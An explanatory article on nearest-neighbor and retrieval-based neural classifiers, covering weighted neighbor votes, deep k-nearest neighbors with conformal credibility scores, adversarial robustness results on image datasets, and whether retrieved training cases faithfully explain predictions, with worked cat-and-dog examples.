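# Nearest-neighbor and retrieval-based neural models as case-based reasoning

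## How a model decides by comparing an input with stored cases

A nearest-neighbor model classifies a new input by finding the most similar stored examples and using their labels to choose the answer. The method is among the oldest in machine learning. Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges presented it formally in 1951, as Lenz, Bollaert and Cornelis (2023) recount in *A unified weighting framework for evaluating nearest neighbour classification*. Neural versions first use a trained network to turn the input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers, then search for the most similar lists among those they have stored. One attraction is that someone who doubts an output can look up the training examples nearest to the input. It is harder to tell whether those examples show why the model produced the output, and much depends on how the model uses them.

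### From an input to a distance

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one of a fixed set of classes. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) gives the example of a program that screens PDF files, for which the classes might be "benign" and "malicious". The class of a training example is called its label.

A neural network computes its answer in stages, which engineers call layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before it and applies a non-linear transformation to them. The parameters of that transformation come from training, in which an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the true labels and adjusts the parameters to shrink the error. A network with $l$ layers therefore computes

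$$f(x) = f_{l-1}(\dots f_1(f_0(x)))$$

In a network for recognizing objects, the early layers typically respond to shapes and colors, later layers respond to parts of objects, and the last layer gives a probability for each class.

The list of numbers that a layer computes for an input is a vector, and it becomes an embedding when someone uses it to measure how far apart two inputs are. The usual measure is Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance of school geometry extended to many dimensions. For two inputs with embeddings $h$ and $h'$ it is

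$$d = \sqrt{\sum_r (h_r - h'_r)^2}$$

where $r$ runs over the positions in the vector. Other measures exist, and the choice affects accuracy. In experiments on 85 datasets, Lenz and colleagues got the best results from Boscovich distance, which adds up the absolute differences along each axis.

Early nearest-neighbor methods measured distance on the raw attributes of an example, which made them vulnerable to irrelevant attributes. Mitchell's textbook chapter *Instance-Based Learning* describes a problem with 20 attributes, of which only 2 matter. Two examples can match exactly on those 2 and still lie far apart because the other 18 dominate the distance. Mitchell's remedy is to rescale each axis to reduce classification error. A neural network can reshape the space much more freely. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (Card, Zhang and Smith, 2018) keeps the distance function fixed and learns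 similarity by training the network to place examples so that this distance works.

### The neighbor vote

A stored training example together with its label is a case, and all the cases that a model can search make up its case store. Given a query (the new input), the k-nearest-neighbor rule finds the $k$ cases at the smallest distance and returns their most common label:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}[y_i = c]$$

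Here $y_i$ is the label of the $i$-th nearest case, the bracket equals 1 when that label is $c$ and 0 otherwise, and "arg max" picks the class with the highest count. With $k = 1$, the query takes the label of its closest case.

Mitchell classifies this as lazy learning. Training consists of storing the examples, and nearly all the computation happens when a query arrives. The algorithm never forms a general description of cats.

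This crude rule does surprisingly well in theory. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Cover (1982) recalls that he and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that the single-nearest-neighbor rule's error rate is at most twice the Bayes minimum, the lowest error any rule could reach on the same information. He writes that half the classification information in an infinite sample lies in the nearest neighbor. The infinite-sample condition matters because real case stores are finite.

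A natural refinement is to give closer cases more say. If $s_i$ is the weight of the $i$-th nearest case, the score of class $c$ is

$$\text{score}(c) = \frac{\sum_{i \le k,\; y_i = c} s_i}{\sum_{i \le k} s_i}$$

and the class with the highest score wins. Equal weights give back the plain count. Lenz and colleagues credit Dudani with the first use of such weights for classification, and the idea met resistance early. Dudani reported fewer errors than the plain vote on a synthetic dataset. Bailey and Jain found that he had counted every tie as an error, and that the advantage disappeared once ties went to a randomly chosen class. They also proved that, as the data grows without limit, no weighting beats the plain vote. Macleod and colleagues answered that on finite problems some weightings do have lower error, and finite problems are the ones people have.

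### Six cases and one query

Suppose a model must label a photograph as cat or dog and has six stored cases. The last column gives each case's weight, $e^{-d^2}$, which falls quickly as the distance $d$ grows.

| Distance from the query | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | cat | 0.779 |
| 0.6 | dog | 0.698 |
| 0.7 | dog | 0.613 |
| 1.0 | cat | 0.368 |
| 1.1 | cat | 0.298 |
| 1.5 | dog | 0.105 |

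With $k = 1$ the answer is cat. With $k = 3$ it is dog, by two votes to one. With $k = 5$ it is cat again, by three to two. An unweighted vote among all six cases is a tie.

The weighted vote over all six breaks the tie in favor of cat. The three cat weights add to 1.445 and the three dog weights to 1.416, so cat gets about 50.5% of the total. Card and colleagues use these weights in their classifier, computing them with a Gaussian function of distance whose width is fixed so that the formula reduces to $e^{-d^2}$.

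Other weightings change the result. Mitchell suggests weighting each case by the inverse square of its distance, which gives cat about 52.5% on these six cases. Dudani's weights fall linearly from 1 for the nearest case to 0 for the $k$-th. Over the five nearest cases, they give dog 1.5 and cat 1.17, so the model chooses dog, whereas a plain count of the same five cases gave cat. The photographs, network and distances are the same throughout. A list of neighbors therefore explains an output only if the reader also knows how many cases the model counted and how it weighted them.

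### Three ways to use the neighbors

Case-based reasoning, an older tradition in artificial intelligence, solves a new problem by finding a similar one already solved and reusing its solution. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, give the example of a physician whose patient reminds him of someone he treated two weeks earlier, and who works from that patient's diagnosis and treatment. Retrieval and reuse are the first steps of a cycle in which the system also revises the old solution and retains the new one. Aamodt and Plaza expect a typical case to hold richly structured information, and they expect the system to adapt an old solution to new circumstances. The six cases above hardly qualify by these standards, because a vector with a class label provides neither rich structure nor adaptation. The neural models still resemble the older systems in relying on particular stored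 examples instead of general rules.

Neural models use those examples in three ways. The most direct is to predict from the neighbors' labels, so a model of this kind cannot make a prediction if its store is empty. Card and colleagues replace the softmax, the usual last step that converts a network's scores into class probabilities, with the weighted vote. Papernot and McDaniel's deep k-nearest neighbors method also predicts from neighbors' labels, which it gathers at every layer of the network.

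In other systems, the neighbors explain a prediction that another model has made. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, describe a network that predicts house prices accurately but doesn't explain its predictions. They pair it with a case retriever that searches the same data, using feature weights extracted from the network to judge which houses are similar. The retriever then shows the user similar houses that sold at similar prices. Keane and Kenny call this pair a twin system. A survey by Sun, Yang and colleagues (2021), *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, describes a simpler variant. After training, the developer saves the network's embedding of every training example, and at test time retrieves the examples closest to the input. In both setups, erasing the stored cases after training would not change the predictions,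 because the network computes them using only its parameters, which it has already learned from the training examples.

Other models fall between these, with the neighbors supplying part of the prediction. Nearest-neighbor language models blend the network's own probabilities for the next word with probabilities computed from similar stored passages. In the cat-and-dog example, suppose a network on its own gives cat 30%, and the model averages that figure equally with the 50.5% from the weighted vote. The blend gives cat about 40%, so the model outputs dog. The retrieved cases slightly favor cat and raise its probability by about ten points, but anyone who saw only those cases would wrongly expect the output to be cat.

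All three arrangements retrieve whole training examples. A part-prototype, by contrast, is a vector learned in training that represents part of an image, such as a bird's beak. Users see it as a patch from a training image. A model built on part-prototypes compares regions of the input with these vectors and bases its decision on how well they match. Papernot and McDaniel, however, use "prototypes" for the whole training examples that their method retrieves.

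### Faithful and merely convincing explanations

An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reports what produced the output, and its plausibility is how convincing people find it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two and that this is dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. In their view, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because it gives the judge a false belief about why the model made the prediction.

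User studies also cannot show whether an explanation is faithful to how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the nicer-looking highlights accompany correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgments measure an explanation's plausibility and should not be used to test its faithfulness.

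A training example can be close to the query in the embedding space and still have had little effect on the network's trained parameters. Yet according to the survey by Sun and colleagues, people who use neighbors to interpret a trained network assume that the closest training examples are the "most contributive" ones. For example, a retrieved photograph of a cat looks like the reason the network labeled another photograph a cat, regardless of what the network computed.

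Models that predict from their neighbors start from a better position, but their explanations still need to be verified. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs verification, and they cite attention, a mechanism by which a network weights parts of its input. Researchers had accepted attention weights as built-in explanations until later experiments cast doubt on them. The six cases show how an explanation can mislead even when the vote itself is visible. Suppose the model takes the weighted vote over all six and outputs cat, but the screen shows only the three nearest, a cat and two dogs. All three contributed to the decision, but the display suggests dog because it omits the two more distant cats, whose combined weight of 0.666 decided the vote.

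Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, because explanations simplify and so lose information. They want researchers to assess how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs. Researchers have not settled how to measure this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

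A faithful explanation of a model that retrieves cases must establish separately whether those cases produced the output and why the model treated them as similar to the input.

When the prediction is computed from the neighbors, arithmetic can largely show whether they caused it. In the weighted vote, cat leads by 0.029 and even the most distant cat has a weight of 0.298, so removing any one of the three cats from the store changes the answer to dog. Removing the dog at distance 1.5 only widens cat's lead. In a twin system, the same deletions from the retriever would change what the user sees but not the prediction, so any argument that the neighbors caused the prediction would have to rely on their role in the network's training.

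This arithmetic takes the distances as given, so it doesn't explain why two cases are similar. The cat at 0.5 may be close to the query because the two animals have the same ears or because both photographs show the same sofa, and the vote is the same either way. Card and colleagues acknowledge that a user of their classifier can see the weight of every training example, but that it is still difficult to explain why the model weighted them as it did.

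## Neighbor votes at every layer of a network

A network computes a different vector for an input at every layer, and two photographs that are close together in one layer may be far apart in another. Papernot and McDaniel's deep k-nearest neighbors method has an input's nearest training examples vote at every layer and adds up the votes. They wanted it to explain predictions and to warn users when the training data offers little support for them. Softmax probabilities give a poor warning because a network can assign a very high probability to a wrong answer on an unfamiliar image.

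Suppose a network labels a picture of a panda "school bus". In Papernot and McDaniel's view, the picture belongs with the pandas when it enters the network, so some layer must have moved its vector toward the buses. Retrieving the picture's nearest neighbors at every layer should show where that happened.

### Counting disagreements

The network needs no special training. After training, the developer runs every training example through the network and saves the output of each layer with the example's label. The case store then holds one set of embeddings per layer.

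When a new input $x$ arrives, the program computes its vector at each layer and retrieves the $k$ cases with the most similar vectors at that layer. Papernot and McDaniel measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which ignores their lengths. The first layers of their networks output tens of thousands of numbers, so they speed up the search with locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to put similar vectors into the same bucket. The program compares the input only with the cases in its bucket, so it can miss a true neighbor.

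Let $\Omega_\lambda(x)$ be the list of $k$ labels retrieved at layer $\lambda$. For each candidate label $j$, the program counts the retrieved labels that differ from $j$ and adds the counts over all $l$ layers:

$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{\lambda=1}^{l} \left|\{\, i \in \Omega_\lambda(x) : i \neq j \,\}\right|$$

This total is the label's nonconformity. Since every layer supplies $k$ labels, the label with the lowest nonconformity is the one with the most votes across all layers.

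In this example, the network has three layers, $k = 5$, and the photograph shows either a cat or a dog. The table gives the number of neighbors that disagree with each label.

| Candidate label | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Nonconformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| dog | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 |

### From a count to a p-value

Three disagreements out of fifteen may be many or few, depending on the task. To find out, the developer sets aside some labeled examples that the network did not train on, and computes the nonconformity of each one with its true label. These are the calibration cases. The p-value of a candidate label is the share of calibration cases whose nonconformity is at least as high:

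$$p_j(x) = \frac{|\{\alpha \in A : \alpha \geq \alpha(x, j)\}|}{|A|}$$

where $A$ is the list of calibration scores. Suppose ten calibration photographs have scores of 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 9. Five of the scores are 3 or higher, so cat has a p-value of 0.5. None reaches 12, so dog has a p-value of 0.

The method predicts the label with the highest p-value, and attaches two numbers to it:

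$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_j p_j(x), \qquad \text{credibility} = \max_j p_j(x), \qquad \text{confidence} = 1 - \max_{j \neq \hat{y}} p_j(x)$$

Here the prediction is "cat", with a credibility of 0.5 and a confidence of 1. The credibility means that half of the calibration photographs fit their own correct labels no better than this one fits "cat", not that "cat" has a 50% chance of being right. Card and colleagues compute a version of credibility from their weighted vote.

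Confidence can be high even when the vote is close. Suppose another photograph gets eight votes for dog and seven for cat. Dog has 7 disagreements and a p-value of 0.2, while cat has 8 and a p-value of 0.1. The model predicts dog with a confidence of 0.9, even though dog won by only one vote. Only the credibility of 0.2 shows that the photograph is unusual. Papernot and McDaniel found high confidence on a large majority of inputs, and they concentrated on credibility.

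The p-values come from conformal prediction, a statistical framework that normally returns the set of all labels whose p-values exceed a chosen error rate $\varepsilon$. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) explains that this set contains the true label with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$, provided that the calibration cases and the new input are exchangeable. Exchangeability roughly means that their order carries no information, as when all of them are random draws from the same source.

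The guarantee requires a small correction to the 2018 formula. Vellore and Jha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*, add 1 to both the count and the number of calibration cases, which in effect includes the new input in its own comparison group. The p-value becomes 6/11 (0.55) for cat and 1/11 (0.09) for dog. The original formula gave dog a p-value of exactly 0, which ten calibration cases are too few to justify. The correction makes little difference with 750 calibration cases.

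Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this guarantee holds for any scoring function and even for a very poor model, whose prediction sets become large. A score made of random numbers would satisfy it too, so the guarantee is no evidence that the neighbors explain the prediction. It is also an average over inputs from the same source as the calibration cases. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that credibility will be low on strange inputs, which has to be tested by experiment.

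### Results on digits and traffic signs

Papernot and McDaniel ran their experiments on three collections of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers from Google Street View (SVHN) and traffic signs in 43 classes (GTSRB). They set $k$ to 75 and held out 750 calibration images for each digit task and 850 for the traffic signs. They used four layers for the digits and five for the signs, so each prediction used 300 votes for a digit and 375 for a sign.

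Replacing the softmax with neighbor votes from every layer barely changed accuracy. The votes scored 99.1% on MNIST, compared with 99.2% for the plain network, 90.9% on SVHN, compared with 90.6%, and 93.6% on GTSRB, compared with 93.4%.

The differences were larger on images from outside the task. Any label that a network trained on digits gives to letters from the NotMNIST collection is wrong. The network's softmax confidence on these letters averaged 33%, and the credibility of the neighbor vote averaged 6%. For MNIST digits rotated by 45 degrees, the averages were 31% and 9%. On the house-number network, photographs of animals and objects got an average softmax confidence of 52% and an average credibility of 15%, and rotated house numbers got 33% and 18%.

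These pairs of numbers are on different scales, so the comparison is less direct than it looks. On ordinary test images, softmax confidence was almost always above 80%, whereas credibility is often much lower even for correct answers. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, rebuilt the method and measured an average credibility of 66% on ordinary MNIST digits. A fall from 66% to 6% is still steeper than a fall from above 80% to 33%, but averages don't show how many letters a given cut-off would catch or how many genuine digits it would reject.

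### Adversarial examples

Papernot and McDaniel also claimed that their method made networks more robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. They generated these with three standard attacks on the plain network, then measured the accuracy of both classifiers on the altered images. In each cell, the first figure is for the plain network and the second is for deep k-nearest neighbors.

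| Attack | MNIST | SVHN | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 27.1% / 54.9% | 9.3% / 28.6% | 12.3% / 22.3% |
| Basic iterative | 0.7% / 16.8% | 4.7% / 17.9% | 6.5% / 13.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.7% / 94.4% | 4.7% / 80.5% | 3.0% / 74.5% |

The neighbor vote recovered some correct answers because, in the first layers, the altered images still had neighbors from their original class. It recovered the most under the Carlini–Wagner attack, where relatively few neighbors matched the network's wrong answer. Under the basic iterative attack, the method was still wrong more than 80% of the time, although most of its wrong predictions had low credibility.

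All three attacks targeted the plain network, so Papernot and McDaniel tried another that targeted the neighbors. It altered each image until its first-layer vector resembled that of an image from a different class. This worked on 19.6% of MNIST images and 70.0% of SVHN images. They argued that the successful alterations had changed what the images show, so that a person would also find them ambiguous or see the wrong digit. They supported this with a grid of altered images but did not measure how people would label them.

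Sitawarin and Wagner replied with a stronger attack. They pointed out that an attacker only needs enough of the neighbors across the layers to come from the wrong class, and doesn't have to imitate one particular image. Their attack optimized for this directly, assuming an attacker who knows the network, the training data and the calibration cases. On MNIST it cut the method's accuracy from 98.8% to 17.4%, while the 2018 attack, under the same limit on how much each pixel could change, left accuracy at 88.9%. A few of the altered digits might also mislead a person, such as a 4 with its top closed so that it resembled a 9.

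Most of the successful attacks had a credibility below 10%, so a user could try rejecting every prediction below that level. Sitawarin and Wagner found that this would lower accuracy on unaltered digits to about 91%, a poor result for MNIST, and that 28% of the altered images would still pass, although they had not designed the attack to raise credibility. They concluded that credibility detects adversarial examples better than softmax confidence does, but may not be enough to eliminate them.

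One of their illustrations shows the five nearest neighbors of a handwritten 6 at each of the four layers. Before any attack, all twenty were sixes. After a successful attack, the first layer's neighbors were still mostly sixes, while nearly all of the last layer's were fives. The layers disagreed much as Papernot and McDaniel had predicted, but the method still output five because it adds the votes from all the layers together, and the later layers outnumbered the first.

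### Neighbor agreement and the importance of words

Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, applied the method to text and used the votes to find which words in a sentence mattered to a prediction. A common test, called leave-one-out, deletes one word and measures how much the network's softmax confidence drops. They measured the drop in neighbor agreement instead.

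Their conformity score $c(x)$ is the share of all retrieved neighbors, over all layers, that carry the predicted label. The importance of the $i$-th word is

$$g(w_i) = c(x) - c(x_{-i})$$

where $x_{-i}$ is the sentence without that word. Suppose 340 of 375 neighbors agree that a film review is positive, and only 250 agree after someone deletes the word "shines". The importance of "shines" is then 90/375, or 0.24.

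The method needs vectors of a fixed size, but sentences vary in length, so Wallace and colleagues represented each sentence by either the last state of a network that reads it word by word or the maximum of each feature over all positions. They replaced hashing with an exact search and kept $k$ at 75. They also stored the network's own prediction for each training example, where Papernot and McDaniel had stored the true label. The vote therefore measures whether the network classifies a new sentence as it classified similar training sentences, including those it got wrong. Accuracy again hardly changed. On SST, a collection of film reviews, it went from 86.7% to 86.6% for one network and from 85.7% to 85.8% for another.

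On the same reviews, which average 20.23 words, neighbor agreement highlighted 3.65 words per sentence. Leave-one-out with softmax confidence highlighted 5.79, and a method based on the network's gradients 5.32. Wallace and colleagues argue that the extra words were mostly irrelevant. For example, both rival methods marked "terribly" as strongly negative in "talented and terribly charismatic", where it intensifies praise. To check whether this was an isolated error, the researchers built 66 positive sentences containing the word and ranked every word in each from most negative to most positive. "Terribly" had an average rank of 1.1 with gradients, 1.68 with softmax confidence and 7.9 with neighbor agreement.

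A short list of sensible words is more convincing to a reader, but convincing explanations can still be unfaithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg warned. The list may also be short partly because the method scores words by counting neighbors' labels. If all 375 neighbors agree and deleting a word moves the sentence's representation only slightly, the labels stay the same and the word scores zero. Wallace and colleagues report a related failure on repetitive reviews. When a review praises a film in four different ways, deleting any one of them changes little, and the method may highlight nothing.

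Their test on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, is better evidence. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Earlier research had found that certain words in the second sentence predict the label. "Nobody" and "sleeping", for example, are common in contradictions, so a model can do well by using such words and ignoring the first sentence. If the network uses this shortcut, a working explanation method should expose it.

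Wallace and colleagues took five giveaway words for each of the three labels and computed each word's average importance rank, where 1 is the most important word in the sentence. Fourteen of the fifteen words ranked higher under neighbor agreement than under softmax confidence. "Tall" had an average rank of 1.09 under neighbor agreement and 2.61 under softmax confidence, "cat" 1.42 and 3.62, and "no" 2.53 and 5.74. The exception was "nobody", which both methods always ranked first. The list of giveaway words came from other researchers, which gives the test an outside reference point. The test still depends on the assumption that the network relied on those words in the sentences where they appeared, which had not been established separately.

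The votes gave plausible word scores, but the neighbors themselves were less useful. Wallace and colleagues looked at the training sentences that the method retrieved for SST and SNLI and found none that a person could interpret.

### Hundreds of votes and a display of ten

A person can't usefully inspect 300 or 375 neighbors, so someone has to choose which ones to show. Papernot and McDaniel's best-known illustration uses a photograph of Barack Obama throwing a football, which a large image classifier had labeled "basketball". They displayed ten training images, all from the last hidden layer and all from the predicted class. Readers can't see disagreement in such a display, because it omits every neighbor with another label and every neighbor from the earlier layers, where the vote may have gone differently. In one of their four-layer digit experiments, ten cases would be only about 3%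 of the votes.

The classifier in that illustration made its prediction in the ordinary way, so the ten images explain the prediction only in the sense that a twin system's cases do. The difference is easy to overlook because a network and its neighbor vote are almost equally accurate.

Even when the votes do produce the output, each case contributes little. In the cat-and-dog example of the previous section, deleting one cat from a store of six could change the answer. With 75 neighbors at each of four layers, deleting one case removes at most four of the 300 votes, and the next-nearest cases take its place. Unless the vote is close, no single case is the reason for the prediction, though displaying a few striking images can make it seem that one is.

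The equal weighting of layers is also hard to justify. Papernot and McDaniel found that the neighbors of ordinary images had more varied labels in the lower layers than in the higher ones. This is expected if early layers respond to colors and shapes that many classes share, but it weakens the assumption that an image starts out among its own class. The nonconformity score can't distinguish this normal early disagreement from late disagreement. Counts of 2, 1 and 0 disagreeing neighbors, from the lowest layer to the highest, give the same total as counts of 0, 1 and 2, even though the neighbors converge on the answer in the first case and drift away from it in the second. Calibration doesn't help, because it uses only the total.

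### Fewer layers or fewer cases

Most work from 2025 and 2026 still checks a network's internal vectors against its training data, but gives up either the many layers or the individual cases. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) compares an input with the average vector of each class at each layer and gives the layers different weights in the vote. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) compresses the outputs of several layers, groups them into clusters and checks whether an input's clusters are typical of its predicted class. *Cluster Paths* (2025) also follows inputs through clusters from layer to layer, and uses deep k-nearest neighbors as a baseline for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Class averages and clusters avoid a search of every training example at every layer, but they leave the user without a particular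 case to look at.

Vellore and Jha keep the cases and use a single layer, partly because searching all of them is expensive. Their system, CONFIDE, works with language models that classify text, and it replaces the count of disagreeing labels with a ratio of distances:

$$A_k(x, y) = \frac{\text{average distance to the } k \text{ nearest cases labeled } y}{\text{average distance to the } k \text{ nearest cases with other labels}}$$

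A low ratio means the input lies closer to cases with label $y$ than to cases with other labels. The user sees both groups of neighbors with their distances, and so also sees evidence against the prediction. *DANCE* (Feng, Reich and colleagues, 2026) also computes conformal scores from neighbors, but first learns a new similarity function for the task on top of a pre-trained network's embeddings.

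To choose a single layer, Vellore and Jha searched over several and often got the best results from a layer before the last. The results were sensitive to the choice, and the best layer for one model and dataset may not suit another. With a well-chosen layer, accuracy was usually close to the network's own or somewhat better. There were exceptions, such as a reading comprehension task on which accuracy fell from 74.7% to 43.0%. The method also needs access to a model's internal vectors, which most commercial language models do not expose.

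CONFIDE's credibility scores can give little warning when the embeddings are at fault. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, a small model answered "true" to 906 of the 1,237 questions whose correct answer was "false". Overall coverage was still close to its target, because the conformal guarantee is an average and the other class made up for the errors. Calibrating each class separately improved coverage for the "false" questions but did not fully fix it. Average credibility was 0.576 on those questions and 0.645 on those whose correct answer was "true", a gap too small to give users much warning. Vellore and Jha attribute the problem to embeddings that place the two classes too close together. Every neighbor method in this section searches the network's own vectors, so a network that confuses two kinds of input may well retrieve neighbors that support the confusion.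 Vellore and Jha describe their retrieved cases as "a plausibility/consistency diagnostic, not a causal explanation".

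## Predictions as weighted averages of training cases

Papernot and McDaniel's method adds a vote among training cases to a network that has already learned to classify in another way, whereas Card and colleagues train the network on the vote itself. Their deep weighted averaging classifier computes its answer only as a weighted sum of training labels, so the cases and their weights show exactly how the labels produced the output. This record is hard to use because every training example has some weight, and there may be hundreds of thousands of examples.

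### The Nadaraya-Watson estimator

The formula is much older than deep learning. Élizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson each published it in 1964 as a way to estimate a number, such as the price of a house, from known features. The method assumes that each observed value $y$ is an unknown function $m(x)$ of the features plus random noise that averages zero. This makes $m(x)$ the average value among all inputs with features $x$:

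$$m(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x] = \frac{\int y\, p(x, y)\, dy}{\int p(x, y)\, dy}$$

Nobody knows the density $p(x, y)$, which measures how common each combination of features and value is. The estimator approximates it by placing a small bump, called a kernel, around every training example. The integrals then turn into sums:

$$\hat{m}(x) = \frac{\sum_i y_i\, K(x, x_i)}{\sum_j K(x, x_j)}$$

The kernel $K$ is large when the two inputs are close. Suppose three houses sold for \$200,000, \$300,000 and \$400,000, and their kernel values with a fourth house are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The estimate for the fourth house is the weighted average of the three prices, \$250,000.

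For classification, $y_i$ is 1 for cases of a given class and 0 for all others, so the weighted average estimates that class's probability. The 50.5% for cat in the six-case example is a Nadaraya-Watson estimate. The estimator works badly on raw inputs with many features, because the examples are then too sparse for distance to indicate similarity reliably. Card and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring distance between the short vectors that a network computes.

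### Replacing the softmax layer

In an ordinary classifier, the softmax works on a final vector $h$ with one score per class. Card and colleagues keep the rest of the network but compute the probabilities from the $t$ training cases:

$$P(y = c \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{t} \mathbb{1}[y_i = c]\; e^{-\lVert h - h_i \rVert^2}}{\sum_{j=1}^{t} e^{-\lVert h - h_j \rVert^2}}$$

Users of kernel methods normally have to choose how quickly the weights fall with distance. Here the choice matters little, because the network can get the same effect as changing this rate by moving its embeddings farther apart or closer together.

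Using the whole training set at every step of training would be too slow. Card and colleagues shuffle the examples into minibatches, small groups that the training algorithm processes together, and predict each member's label from the other members. For member $j$ of minibatch $\mathcal{B}$,

$$\hat{P}(y_j = c \mid x_j) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{B} \setminus \{j\}} \mathbb{1}[y_i = c]\; e^{-\lVert h_j - h_i \rVert^2}}{\sum_{l \in \mathcal{B} \setminus \{j\}} e^{-\lVert h_j - h_l \rVert^2}}$$

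and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the true label. An example must not vote on itself. Its distance to itself is 0, which gives it the maximum weight of 1, so the network could reach a low loss just by moving all the examples far apart.

Let $\alpha_i$ be the share of the total weight that belongs to member $i$, and $P$ the current probability of the true label. The derivative of the loss with respect to the squared distance $d_i^2$ is $\alpha_i(1/P - 1)$ if member $i$ has the same label as $j$, and $-\alpha_i$ if it doesn't. Training therefore pulls examples of the same class together and pushes examples of different classes apart. Members with almost no weight hardly affect the update.

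Each epoch, or pass through the training data, took about 50% longer than for a softmax model of the same size. Most of the extra time went into embedding the entire training set after each epoch to check performance on held-out data. After training, the developer can compute the embeddings once and store only those short vectors.

The averaging model's accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the softmax model's on eight of nine datasets, which included tables, images and text. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the averaging model scored 0.897 and the softmax model 0.898. The exception was Covertype, where the task is to predict the type of forest from terrain data. There the averaging model scored 0.760 and the softmax model 0.774. The averaging model's predicted probabilities were slightly more accurate than the softmax model's on four datasets and slightly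 less accurate on five.

The developer can also choose the length of $h$, which no longer has to equal the number of classes. If $h$ has only two numbers, a user can plot the whole case store and see where a query falls. Using two numbers slightly lowered accuracy on Fashion MNIST, a collection of clothing images.

### How many cases make a complete explanation

A user who reads the cases in order of weight can stop once the rest can't change the label. Let $S_a(k)$ be the total weight of the leading class among the first $k$ cases, and $S_b(k)$ that of the runner-up. The label is settled when

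$$S_a(k) - S_b(k) > \sum_{i > k} w_i$$

Beyond this point, the runner-up would still lose if every remaining case belonged to it. The table applies the condition to the six cases.

| Cases read | Cat total | Dog total | Leader's margin | Remaining weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.779 | 0 | 0.779 (cat) | 2.082 |
| 2 | 0.779 | 0.698 | 0.081 (cat) | 1.384 |
| 3 | 0.779 | 1.311 | 0.532 (dog) | 0.771 |
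| 4 | 1.147 | 1.311 | 0.164 (dog) | 0.403 |
| 5 | 1.445 | 1.311 | 0.134 (cat) | 0.105 |

Only after the fifth case does the margin exceed the remaining weight, so the misleading three-case display described earlier stopped two cases too soon.

Even five cases explain only the label, not the probability of cat, which could be anywhere from 50.5% to 54.2% depending on the sixth case. If the model predicts a number such as a price, a few cases can't settle the answer, because every case with a different price shifts it a little.

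In a large store, many distant cases can outweigh a few close ones. A case at distance 0.5 has a weight of 0.779 and a case at distance 2 has a weight of only 0.018, but 43 cases at distance 2 together outweigh the closer one. Card and colleagues found that most test inputs needed "a substantial proportion" of the nearest training cases to settle the label. They did not report the proportion, but it clearly amounts to far more cases than anyone would read.

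They proposed showing only the $k$ nearest cases as an approximate explanation and measured how often a weighted vote among those cases gave the same label as the full model.

| Dataset | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Movie reviews (IMDB) | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Stack Overflow questions | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
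| Covertype | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

On Covertype, the nearest case has a different label from the prediction about a quarter of the time. Even 100 cases are misleading for one input in six. Covertype is also the dataset where the averaging model lost accuracy, perhaps because its classes overlap in the embedding space.

High agreement between the nearest cases and the full model is weaker evidence than it appears. In the six-case example, the nearest case agrees with the full model but does not determine its prediction. Agreement can also be high because a class forms such a tight cluster that almost any nearby case would have the right label. In one of Card and colleagues' examples, the model predicts that a 31-year-old transport worker from census data earns at most \$50,000 a year. The five nearest cases all have a weight of 0.999. If a thousand other people in the data are equally close,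 each of the five contributes about a tenth of a percent to the prediction, and the five displayed cases are only a small sample of the model's evidence.

### Credibility from the total weight

Dividing by the total weight hides how far away the cases are. Suppose every squared distance in the six-case example grew by 4.6. All the weights would fall to about a hundredth of their old values, and cat would still get 50.5%. Card and colleagues therefore measure a label's nonconformity from the weights before the division:

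$$\eta(x, c) = -\sum_{i=1}^{t} \mathbb{1}[y_i = c]\; e^{-\lVert h - h_i \rVert^2}$$

The score is high when few cases of the class lie near the input. The calibration cases then determine credibility, as in Papernot and McDaniel's method.

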